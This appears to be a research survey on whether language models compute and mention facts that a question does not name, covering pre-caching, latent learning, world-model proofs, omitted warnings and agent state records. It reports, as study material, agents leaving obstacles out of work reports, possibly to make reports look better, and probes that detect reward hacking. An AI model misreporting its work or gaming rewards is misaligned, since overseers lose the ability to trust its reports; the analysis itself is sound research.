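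In ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for one that couldn't use earlier positions. Breadcrumbs alone thus provided about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was better at the first few tokens of a text, where all its computation went toward predicting the next token, but it soon fell behind.

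The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. However, these runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the gap partly reflects how much a short period of myopic training disrupts a finished model. If the trend continues, pre-caching could matter much more in the frontier models of late 2026, but no one has published measurements at that scale. The 64-token passages also left little room for a fact to become useful much later.

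### Features with no immediate use

The gradient contains another source of features, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add to the account. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if a perfect predictor of the next token could do without it. The disc at d in the single-row Othello game is an example, because its colour doesn't affect Black's legal moves. For any layer and position, they split the training signal into three parts:

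- **Direct:** the feature helps predict the next token. The colour at d gets no support from this.
- **Pre-cached:** later positions attend to this one and use the feature. The colour at d may decide which moves are legal a turn later.
- **Shared:** the model applies the same parameters at every position. In many other games and turns, a disc's colour does affect the next move, so training develops a way to compute it, and the model then computes it here too.

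Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random Othello games, then repeated the training with the same starting parameters and order of games. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the signal moved a tile's representation towards its final form. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive number means that part of the signal helped the representation develop.

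| Training signal | Tiles that affect the legal moves | Tiles that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| Combined | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

The direct signal didn't clearly reward representing tiles that had no effect on the legal moves, but the other two signals were enough for the model to represent them. Probes recovered these tiles less accurately than other tiles, especially in deeper layers. These results fit the weak tendency towards next-token partitions that Vafa and colleagues found, and they give a reason why it isn't stronger.

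Most of the support for representing tiles with no immediate use seems to have come from the shared signal. The model may therefore represent much of the board as a side effect of needing each tile at other times. If the same is true of language models, they should tend to work out the kinds of fact that often mattered in training, even when those facts don't matter in the current text. Kinds of fact that rarely affected the training text would get little support from any of the three signals.

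Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is much larger than in GPT-2, so the amount of pre-caching must depend on more than a model's size. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally decodable in both kinds of model. Of the features they studied, only a passage's position in the original story depended on pre-caching.

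Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, the model family that Jerpelea used as a writer, they estimated the balance between the signals from the finished 2-billion-parameter model. They removed a feature $w$ at position $i$ and measured how much the prediction of each following token changed. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, then

$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

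is high for features that mainly affect later tokens and low for those that mainly affect the next one. Features related to code and other formal text were more common at both extremes. When the researchers strengthened features with a high $Q$, the model wrote more code and punctuation than usual. Programs often define something long before using it, so it is plausible that code rewards preparation more than most prose does.

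They also checked whether the features with a high $Q$ were the ones that let a linear predictor guess tokens several places ahead, and found that these features contributed less than the others. The ability to predict later tokens from current activations therefore seems to come mostly from breadcrumbs, and it isn't good evidence that a model is preparing for the future. $Q$ describes what a feature does in the finished model, which may differ from why the feature developed.

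### Facts stored during training

Unlike a fact in a prompt, a fact from the training texts is available later only if training has stored it in the parameters in a usable form. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training often fails to do this for facts that the training tasks don't require.

The term latent learning comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When the researchers put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to the food or water. They had learned where it was when they did not yet need it.

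Lampinen and colleagues tested whether transformers do the same, using made-up codebooks that pair 40 input symbols with output symbols. Some training texts listed a codebook's pairs, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, some pairs appeared in the lists but never in the encoded messages. After training, the models could recite the lists. They could also encode messages with the unused pairs when the list was in the prompt, but they almost always failed without it.

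The models had a similar problem with reversed relations. Models trained on a fact like "Plato taught Aristotle" could say whom Plato taught, but not who taught Aristotle, unless the original sentence was in the prompt. They failed even though they had learned to reverse relations. The training texts contained 19,800 reversed facts, and the test used 200 others that the models had seen in only one direction.

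A third test was closer to the rats' maze. Agents learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and then had to find the other five, which they had passed many times. They did much worse on these, although they sometimes found them by exploring.

The models could recite the information, so it was in their parameters, but training had stored it in a form tied to how the training texts used it. The researchers then added "oracle retrieval", which puts at least one relevant training text into the context, usually with some irrelevant ones. With it, the models did very well on the codebooks and reversed relations. The maze agents also improved but remained far from perfect.

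Retrieval worked well only if the training texts had also taught the models to use one part of a text to complete another. Without such texts, accuracy was about 12% on reversed relations and 6% on codebooks, even with retrieval. The researchers made sure a relevant text was included, so the results don't show that a system could find the right text itself.

Models without retrieval could often infer a missing fact when it resembled others in the training texts. For example, they could infer that eagles have wings from the fact that other birds do. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that other studies have found language models combining facts from separate training texts, though usually with low success rates.

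These failures support the view that training rewards a model for keeping facts mainly in the ways they are used during training. They are weaker evidence about how models handle a situation described in a prompt. When the facts were in the prompt, the same models could use the unused pairs and reverse the relations, which fits the account that a model keeps the text available and works out the answer when asked.

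### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can do and prove what it must have learned. In their setting, an agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

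- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of what each action leads to don't change over time, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent observes the complete state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

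Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.7, and the robot can always return to the closed door and try again. It must push ten times, and its goal can be either for the door to open at most $r$ times or for it to open more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals, and so reveals its choice.

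| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches at $r=7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10. An imperfect agent might choose wrongly when the two chances are close, so its switch only gives a range for the probability. Longer sequences narrow the range. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and at most 0.0105 for depth 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank at about this rate even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

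Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve in the next step. Such an agent needs to know that pushing is more likely to open the door than pulling, but not how likely either is to work.

The theorem thus ties what an agent must know to the range of goals it can achieve. The method estimates one probability at a time, using goals that involve the relevant action. An agent that never has to deal with the door could be excellent at everything else without knowing how often a push opens it. This agrees with the REPLACE experiments, in which training on one kind of plan mainly strengthened information about that plan.

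Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the complete state. The extension requires $\delta$ to be less than 1/2, because otherwise an agent could qualify by tossing a coin between the two options, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, choices between just two sequences are enough to estimate the probabilities.

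Oddly, the extension implies that an agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

### A model of change and a record of the present

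These theorems guarantee a model that contains the probability that a push opens the door, but not whether the door is open now. Similarly, a language model could represent exactly what REMOVE does without computing that the clock is now alone in Box 2. Richens and colleagues distinguish models that predict changes from representations of the current state, such as the boards that probes recover from OthelloGPT. Their agent doesn't need to record the current state, because it observes that state at every step.

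An agent that can't observe everything may still not need a record of what it can no longer see. In Cifuentes's proof, such an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random, without keeping track of where it is. To show that an agent needs a record, a theorem would have to use goals that depend on something the agent observed earlier and can't observe again, such as fetching a key from the drawer where the agent saw Anna hide it.

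## Errors when the question does not name what matters

An agent sent to fetch a key has a goal that names the key, but people's questions often leave out the fact that matters most to them. Suppose Maya tells an assistant on a Friday that she left her van keys in a green coat, that Tom took the coat to the dry cleaner that morning, and that the cleaner is now closed until Monday. She says she is driving the van to her sister's house on Saturday, a two-hour drive, and asks when to set off to arrive by noon.

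The correct answer to Maya's question is "at ten o'clock." But she won't be driving anywhere at ten, because the keys are locked in the shop. She hasn't said so directly, so the assistant would have to combine what she wrote about the keys with what she wrote about the coat.

### Three causes of a missing warning

A model that answers "at ten o'clock" and adds nothing could have left out the warning for any of these reasons:

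1. It never worked out where the keys are.
2. It encoded that the keys are at the cleaner's, but this had no influence on what it wrote.
3. It took the location of the keys into account, but treated it as outside the request because Maya asked only about the time.

The causes predict different things about the model's activations.

| Cause | Is the keys' location decodable before the answer? | Does it affect the decision about what to mention? |
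|---|---|---|
| Never worked out | no | no |
| Encoded but unused | yes | no |
| Judged outside the request | yes | yes |

Asking the model where the keys are won't separate these causes, because the question could prompt the model to work out the location. A probe that reads the activations before anyone mentions the keys again is a better test, though a failed probe isn't conclusive.

Distinguishing the second cause from the third is harder. Researchers could edit the activations to represent the keys as being at home, but a model that treats the keys as irrelevant to the question will answer "at ten o'clock" with or without the edit. Written reasoning sometimes helps. If the model writes that the keys are at the cleaner's but that Maya asked only about the time, it represented the fact but left it out of its answer. Reasoning that doesn't mention the keys is only weak evidence that the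 model didn't represent their location, because models don't write down everything they compute.

### The inattentional gap

Inattentional blindness is a person's failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on a task. In one experiment, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit. In another, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules (small lumps) failed to report an image of a gorilla inserted in the scan. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested seven commercial models for similar behaviour in June 2026.

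The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of medical scans. Each combined one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a collapsed lung presses on the heart. Four models received every description with three different instructions:

- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
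- The strict instruction was to report only the nodule and not to mention anything else.
- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.

Two language models judged whether each response reported the dangerous finding, and Shin counted it as reported only if both agreed. The open instruction served as the control. If $R_{m,i}$ is 1 when model $m$ reports the finding in description $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the inattentional gap for that description is

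$$IG_{m,i}=R_{m,i}^{\text{open}}-R_{m,i}^{\text{task}}.$$

The average covers only descriptions for which $R_{m,i}^{\text{open}}=1$, so findings that the model was unable to report don't count as omissions.

In a second experiment, Shin added a translucent disc or a yellow star to 12 images, nearly all chest X-rays, and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding or the star under the narrower instructions.

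| Model | Finding, focused instruction | Finding, strict instruction | Star, while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% |

With the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time, and they reported the star in 79% to 96% of images. The comparison is slightly less reliable for GPT-4o, which also claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of images without one when asked to describe everything. In 36 written driving scenarios, where the unrequested facts were road hazards, the models omitted less and still reported some hazards even under the strict instruction.

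The focused instruction is the most worrying case, because a doctor might well ask for a work-up of a nodule without meaning to exclude a collapsed lung. But the 8% and 9% may be too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response and would have missed a warning near the end. When Shin repeated this part three weeks later and had the judges read full responses, the two OpenAI models reported the finding about 20% of the time. The models still completed the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten. The 64 descriptions also come from only a few templates. An interval that accounts for this runs from 0% to 23% for GPT-4o's original figure.

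Shin then gave 24 of the descriptions to three more capable models. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never reported the finding under either narrow instruction, but it often used up its token limit before answering. That left only nine descriptions for the focused comparison and 21 for the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the prompt forbade any safety caveat and warned that mentioning one would count as failure. Newer models have replaced all seven, and Opus 4.8 differed so much from the others that it is risky to guess how the newer ones would do.

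### Shorter answers and a second reader

Some of the omissions may occur because the models write short answers. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With no questions, the models reported the dangerous finding every time. With one, the rate fell almost to zero and the average response shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three, responses averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Shin concludes that a narrow request limits how much a model commits to reporting, which leaves less room for anything else. But the number of questions and the length of the answer changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

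Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model checked the report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the original description and GPT-4o mini's report on the nodule, and had to flag any critical finding missing from the report. GPT-4o mini had omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Claude flagged it every time. On 24 descriptions without a dangerous finding, Claude raised three false alarms, but it did not invent an emergency in any of them. It disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule in one, and in the other two it objected that the report did not state that the patient was otherwise stable or clear.

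### What the open instruction can identify

The control shows that a model can recognize and report the finding, but it doesn't distinguish between the three causes. An instruction to report all significant findings is a query that covers the collapsed lung, so the model may assess the lung's importance only because of that instruction. The same is true of the second reader, whose instructions covered the kind of fact that was missing.

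Shin attributes the errors to reporting because the models recover the finding when asked openly. That is plausible for the written descriptions, which state the finding and leave the model little to work out except how serious it is. Reporting, the third cause, is also the natural explanation for the results under the strict instruction, which the four models in the main experiment obeyed every time. The cause is less clear for the images, because a model that is counting ribs may never have processed the star.

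The best evidence that a model weighed the finding against the request comes from Opus 4.8, which introduced one warning as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". But a case where Opus 4.8 gave the warning doesn't show what happened inside GPT-4o when that model gave no warning.

One could object that a model told to report only the nodule has made no mistake when it does so. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. This supports comparing how people and models behave, but people who miss the gorilla haven't noticed it, whereas an obedient model may have fully encoded the collapsed lung.

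### When the missing fact changes the answer

"At ten o'clock" is at least a correct answer to Maya's question. In other cases, ignoring an unstated fact makes the answer wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, describe someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

A correct answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model took the car into account, because it might tend to choose the more cautious option anyway. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each question with one where the constraint doesn't apply. The pair below is a made-up example.

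| Errand at a car wash 50 metres away | Best answer | Model that considers only distance | Model that always recommends driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | drive | walk | drive |
| Buy a gift voucher | walk | walk | drive |

Each of these models gets one question right without taking account of where the car needs to be, but a model must change its answer with the errand to get both right.

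Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, partly on a new set of such pairs that people had checked. The unstated constraint influenced the models' decisions but didn't determine them. The models missed constraints like the one in the car-wash question and applied others that weren't there. Ordinary accuracy overstated the ability of all ten and ranked them differently from the paired scores. Prompt changes that had seemed to fix the problem mostly didn't help under paired scoring, which suggests they had made the models more cautious in general.

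*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) proposes a test that comes closer to identifying the cause. Its conditions include the following:

- A linear probe can decode from the model's activations whether the constraint applies.
- The probe is equally accurate when the constraint applies and when it doesn't.
- Copying activations from a prompt that states the constraint corrects the answer, without changing answers to questions where the constraint is absent.

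Meeting all these conditions would be good evidence for the second cause, which is the conclusion stated in the paper's title. The third condition wouldn't be enough without the first, because the copied activations could supply a fact that the model had never computed. The test doesn't fully rule out the third cause, but that cause is less likely here, because a model that had computed that the car must be at the car wash would probably treat this as relevant to whether to drive.

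The same paper finds that models err in different directions. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B tended to ignore constraints that applied. Seven others, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to give the answer that fits the constraint even when the constraint was absent.

Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the prompt states the decisive fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 500 everyday scenarios, each with two possible answers and a stated constraint that determines which is right. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%. At least one of the four failed on 211 of the scenarios, so the errors weren't confined to a few confusing questions. The paper attributes the errors to models following a more prominent cue elsewhere in the prompt.

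For agents, the fact that matters may not even be in context until they look for it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models in 205 simulated scenarios where the user's request seems simple but a good solution must respect something unstated, such as a privacy boundary or the risk of a catastrophe. The agent could discover these constraints by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. A failure could have any of the three causes, or the agent may never have checked. The test dates from February 2026, so the score isn't a good estimate for the frontier models of late 2026.

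### Noticing that something is missing

Sometimes the important fact is an absence, such as a step that someone has deleted from a procedure. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can identify what is missing from an edited copy of a document when it also has the original. The documents are poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, on texts that averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

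The paper's explanation is that attention works by finding positions in a text, and a deleted line has no position in the edited copy. A model has to find the line in the original and then establish that nothing in the copy matches it. That makes the first cause especially likely for absences, because a model can detect them only by comparing the two texts, and nothing in particular prompts it to do so unless someone asks.

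*AbsenceBench* asks models to find omissions, so it does not measure whether they would mention one unprompted. The score is also well over a year older than the frontier models of late 2026.

### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out of its reports

OpenAI described a related problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). It reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

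The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes these as "known obstacles". If "known" means the models had worked out that the file was missing, that rules out the first cause. But it could mean only that an error message appeared earlier in the record of the work. An agent may run into an error, try something else and write its report many steps later, when it may no longer be using the information from that error.

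The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) points to a possibility outside the three causes. A model might leave out an obstacle because the report looks better without it. Such a model would know about the obstacle and use that knowledge, but not for the judgment the user asked for. Someone who requests a report on a task presumably wants to know that a file was missing, so the omission would be hard to defend as a narrow reading of the request.

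A more ordinary explanation is that Astra's reports may be shorter and so have less room for obstacles. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI's guide for developers describes Astra as more concise by default and suggests that developers reconsider existing instructions to be concise. In Shin's experiment, the shortest answers left out the most. Comparing reports of the same length from the old and new models would help to test this explanation.

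The success of the added instructions doesn't settle the matter, because every explanation predicts it. Suppose the instruction is to mention anything that blocked the work:

- If the model hadn't worked out that the file was missing, the instruction gives it a reason to check.
- If the fact was encoded but unused, the instruction gives it a role in the answer.
- If the model had judged the fact outside the request, the request now includes it.
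- If the model was hiding the obstacle, it now has an explicit order to disclose it.
- If the report was merely too short, the model has to add a sentence.

OpenAI can examine the models' activations, so it could test whether they encode the fact that the file is missing while a model writes a report without the extra instruction. The results for unstated constraints suggest that some of the tasks should have no obstacle, to check that the instruction doesn't also lead the models to report problems that never occurred.

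### When leaving something out is the right choice

Most of what a model could add to an answer wouldn't help the person who asked. Maya doesn't need to hear that her coat is green. A radiologist who has already read the whole scan may want only the nodule's measurements, and could reasonably be annoyed by a warning about a lung that another doctor is already treating. On this view, leaving out unrequested detail normally helps the user, and whether an omission is an error depends on what was at stake.

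A simple rule expresses the idea. Let $p$ be the probability that the user doesn't know the fact and would act differently because of it, $L$ the loss this would prevent, and $c$ the cost of reading the extra words. The fact is worth mentioning if

$$pL>c.$$

For the van keys, $c$ is only one extra sentence, which could prevent a wasted Saturday. For a tension pneumothorax, $L$ is so large that the warning is justified even if the doctor almost certainly knows. But $c$ isn't always small. Shin accepts that reporting everything on every input would have drawbacks for any deployed system, and notes that false alarms can lead people to pay less attention to warnings. A rate of three false alarms in 24 harmless cases would produce many false alarms in a hospital that screens thousands of patients.

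This view is a good objection to counting every omission as a failure. It also means that a high reporting rate isn't enough to show good judgement. Shin tested the second reader on the harmless descriptions but didn't test Opus 4.8 on them, so we can't tell from the results whether Opus 4.8 reports dangerous findings selectively or would add trivial ones just as readily.

But the defence applies only if the model weighed the fact. A model that never worked out where the keys are, or encoded their location without using it, can't have decided that the warning wasn't worth Maya's time. When the omitted fact is trivial, such a model gives the same short answer as one with good judgement. We can tell them apart only by changing the stakes while keeping the question the same. If Maya had spare keys at home, a model with good judgement could just answer "at ten o'clock", but if she had no spare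 keys, it should warn her.

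## Ways to recover facts that no question names

An assistant could have caught Maya's problem by keeping a list of where things are. After reading that the keys were in the coat and that Tom took the coat to the dry cleaner, it would have written "van keys: dry cleaner, closed until Monday". The location of the keys would then have been in the text before she asked when to set off, even though she didn't ask about it.

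Asking the model to fill in such a list asks about every item on it, so combining the sentence about the keys with the one about the coat becomes part of the task. The model also writes the result into the text, where it can attend to it later instead of working it out again. But the list covers only the kinds of fact someone chose to include. For example, a list of belongings that would help Maya wouldn't help a doctor whose patient has a collapsed lung.

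### Summaries, formats and maps

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested written records in games that take many moves. Each open-weight model, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, received either the full history of the game or a summary of at most 25 tokens that it rewrote after every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves three disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, the player collects a message and carries it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The table gives scores for four of the eight models, where 1 means complete success.

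| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

A Hanoi player needs to know only the arrangement of the disks, so a short summary can be complete. Messenger summaries often left out something important, such as one by Llama-3.1-8B that listed the characters nearby but not how far away they were. In a third set of games, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stopped too early.

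A correct record isn't always enough either. In a separate set of Hanoi runs, Wong and colleagues replaced the models' summaries with the true arrangement. DeepSeek-R1-14B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.57, but the smallest model's fell from 0.16 to zero. The record's format also matters. When the researchers described the current position as a dictionary of lists instead of in prose, Llama-3.3-70B's Hanoi score fell from 0.67 to 0.27. Prose was the safest format across models.

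Wong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B find an object in a small grid world and pick it up. The model succeeded in 24% of runs with a summary alone, 68% when it also drew a text map as part of its reasoning, and only 16% when it was given a correct map instead. They conclude that the benefit comes from the reasoning needed to draw the map, but note that the supplied map's format may have been unfamiliar. Neither of the other two models they compared clearly benefited from drawing maps, and in an easier task drawing them reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success from 96% to 60%. If their explanation is right, a written record helps partly because writing it makes the model work out the facts, and a finished record from elsewhere may not have the same effect.

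### Records that replace the history

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, let an ordinary program keep the record. After every step, the program $\phi$ computes a new record $s_t$ from the old one, the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$ and the latest observation $o_t$:

$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reads this record and the task instruction but not the history. The researchers had the same model propose and repair candidate programs. They favoured short records, as long as the agent's success rate stayed within 10% of its rate with the full history.

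They did this separately for ten families of tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. On 254 new tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the records, 80.2% with the full history, and 71.9% with only the most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the record. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. The records reduced the agent's input by up to 71%. But in two families, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

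To find out which entries mattered, the researchers hid one group of them at a time from the agent while the program kept updating the complete record.

| Hidden entries | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
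| Objects the agent holds | −8.5 |
| Current location | −5.2 |
| Goal | +0.5 |

Hiding the goal made no difference because the instruction already contains it. Hiding the entries that record which objects are clean had the largest single effect. Success on the cleaning tasks fell from 73% to 4% because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent never mentioned these entries in its written reasoning, so a developer who kept only what the agent visibly used would have deleted them.

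These losses are more serious than a failure to work something out, because an agent that sees only a record can't recover what the record omits. A model that hasn't worked out where Maya's keys are can still return to her message. The search also encourages omissions, because it penalizes length and measures success on one family of tasks. The program for moving an object to a new place has no entry for whether the object is clean, and it clears its list of places left to search once it finds the object. An agent that switched to a cleaning task with this record would lack the information it needed. Chittepu and colleagues make a similar point about switching models, since a record designed for one may leave out what another needs. Keeping the history alongside the record would avoid the problem but give up most of the savings.

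### Recording events without their results

A phone screen often doesn't show facts that determine what happens next. If someone moves a file and returns to the home screen, the screen looks the same as if they had cancelled the move. For *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of histories from real Android apps. Both histories in a pair end with the same screen and the same next action, but the action has different results. They then tested models that predict the next screen and that agents can use for planning. The table shows how often one of these models, Code2World-8B, predicted the next screen correctly for both histories in a pair.

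| Information added to the screen and action | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Full history | 15.6% |
| Hidden state, as a general model inferred it from the full history | 12.6% |
| Hidden state, as the same model inferred it from the best agent memory | 35.4% |
| Hidden state, as a specially trained model inferred it | 77.4% |
| True hidden state | 86.5% |

The zero is unavoidable, because a model that makes one prediction for each input can't be right about two different results. The low scores for agent memories are more informative. These memories are written notes that help an agent complete its task and mainly describe what it has done. The researchers built pairs of histories with the same successful and cancelled operations but swapped which object each operation affected. The general model often inferred the same state from both histories. It also made mistakes when the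 memory explicitly recorded what had happened to each object.

A note that Tom took the coat to the cleaner has the same weakness, because someone still has to work out what happened to the keys. A record is more useful if it states the consequences of each event.

The specially trained model, with only 2 billion parameters, recovered the exact hidden state 88.6% of the time. The general model did so 24.6% to 42.5% of the time, depending on whether it received the history or one of the memories. However, Liu and colleagues trained the small model on annotated examples of four kinds of state: file locations, clipboard contents, list order and timer status. Its instructions specify which of these to recover, so it still depends on someone naming the kind of fact. On a broader set of phone tasks, adding this model's output to the planning system raised two agents' success rates by only 2.0 and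 2.6 percentage points.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, describe a training method that doesn't need annotated states. During training, a small extra network receives the model's last-layer activation $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$. It must predict the model's next activation without looking back at the text:

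$$\hat h_{t+1}=f_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda_1 D(h_{t+1},\hat h_{t+1})+\lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

The second term measures the distance between the real and predicted activations, and the third compares the token probabilities they produce. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these terms. Developers can discard the extra network after training.

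A box story shows why this could make a model work out facts early. Suppose the clock starts in Box 2, the text moves everything from Box 2 into Box 5, and the next words are "Box 5 contains the". An ordinary model can look back for the clock after it reaches these words. The extra network can't look back, so it has to predict the activation after "Box" from the one before it, then the activation after "5", and so on until it predicts one that makes "clock" likely. For every step to succeed, the activation at the end of the story must already contain the clock's location.

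Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the tokens and the activations perfectly, each activation must contain everything in the earlier text that helps predict what follows. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In practice, the predictions are imperfect and an activation has limited capacity. The method also doesn't reward keeping facts that never affect the later text.

The next table compares ordinary training with this method and with multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. The first three rows come from models trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan.

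| Test | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| The same, with frequent random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two different routes to one junction | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Arithmetic puzzles solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Average on eight language benchmarks | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

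The junction test comes closest to measuring whether a model keeps a consistent record of the present. If two routes reach the same junction and have the same destination, the model should continue both in the same way. The improvement from 65% to 71% is progress, but many inconsistencies remain. On the detours and puzzles, multi-token prediction achieved nearly all of the same gain, so most of that gain may come from learning to look ahead.

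The language benchmarks used models with 1.3 billion parameters, and Teoh and colleagues call the improvement modest. The new method also made those models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same method and applies it throughout each document, so it also shapes what the model stores while reading the context. The box story would test more directly whether such training helps with facts no one asks about. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the extra loss, and probe both for the clock before the text names Box 5 again.

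### Probes need someone to name the fact

When a model computes a fact but leaves it out of its answer, a monitor might find the fact in the model's activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that use activations to detect, in real time, reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). But Goodfire already knew which behaviour it wanted to detect.

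A hospital could similarly train a probe to detect when a model represents that a patient has a collapsed lung. But no one is likely to train a probe to detect that van keys are in a coat at the dry cleaner. Propositional probes can read several facts at once, but only from lists that someone fixed in advance. With probes, therefore, the developer rather than the user must anticipate which kinds of fact will matter.

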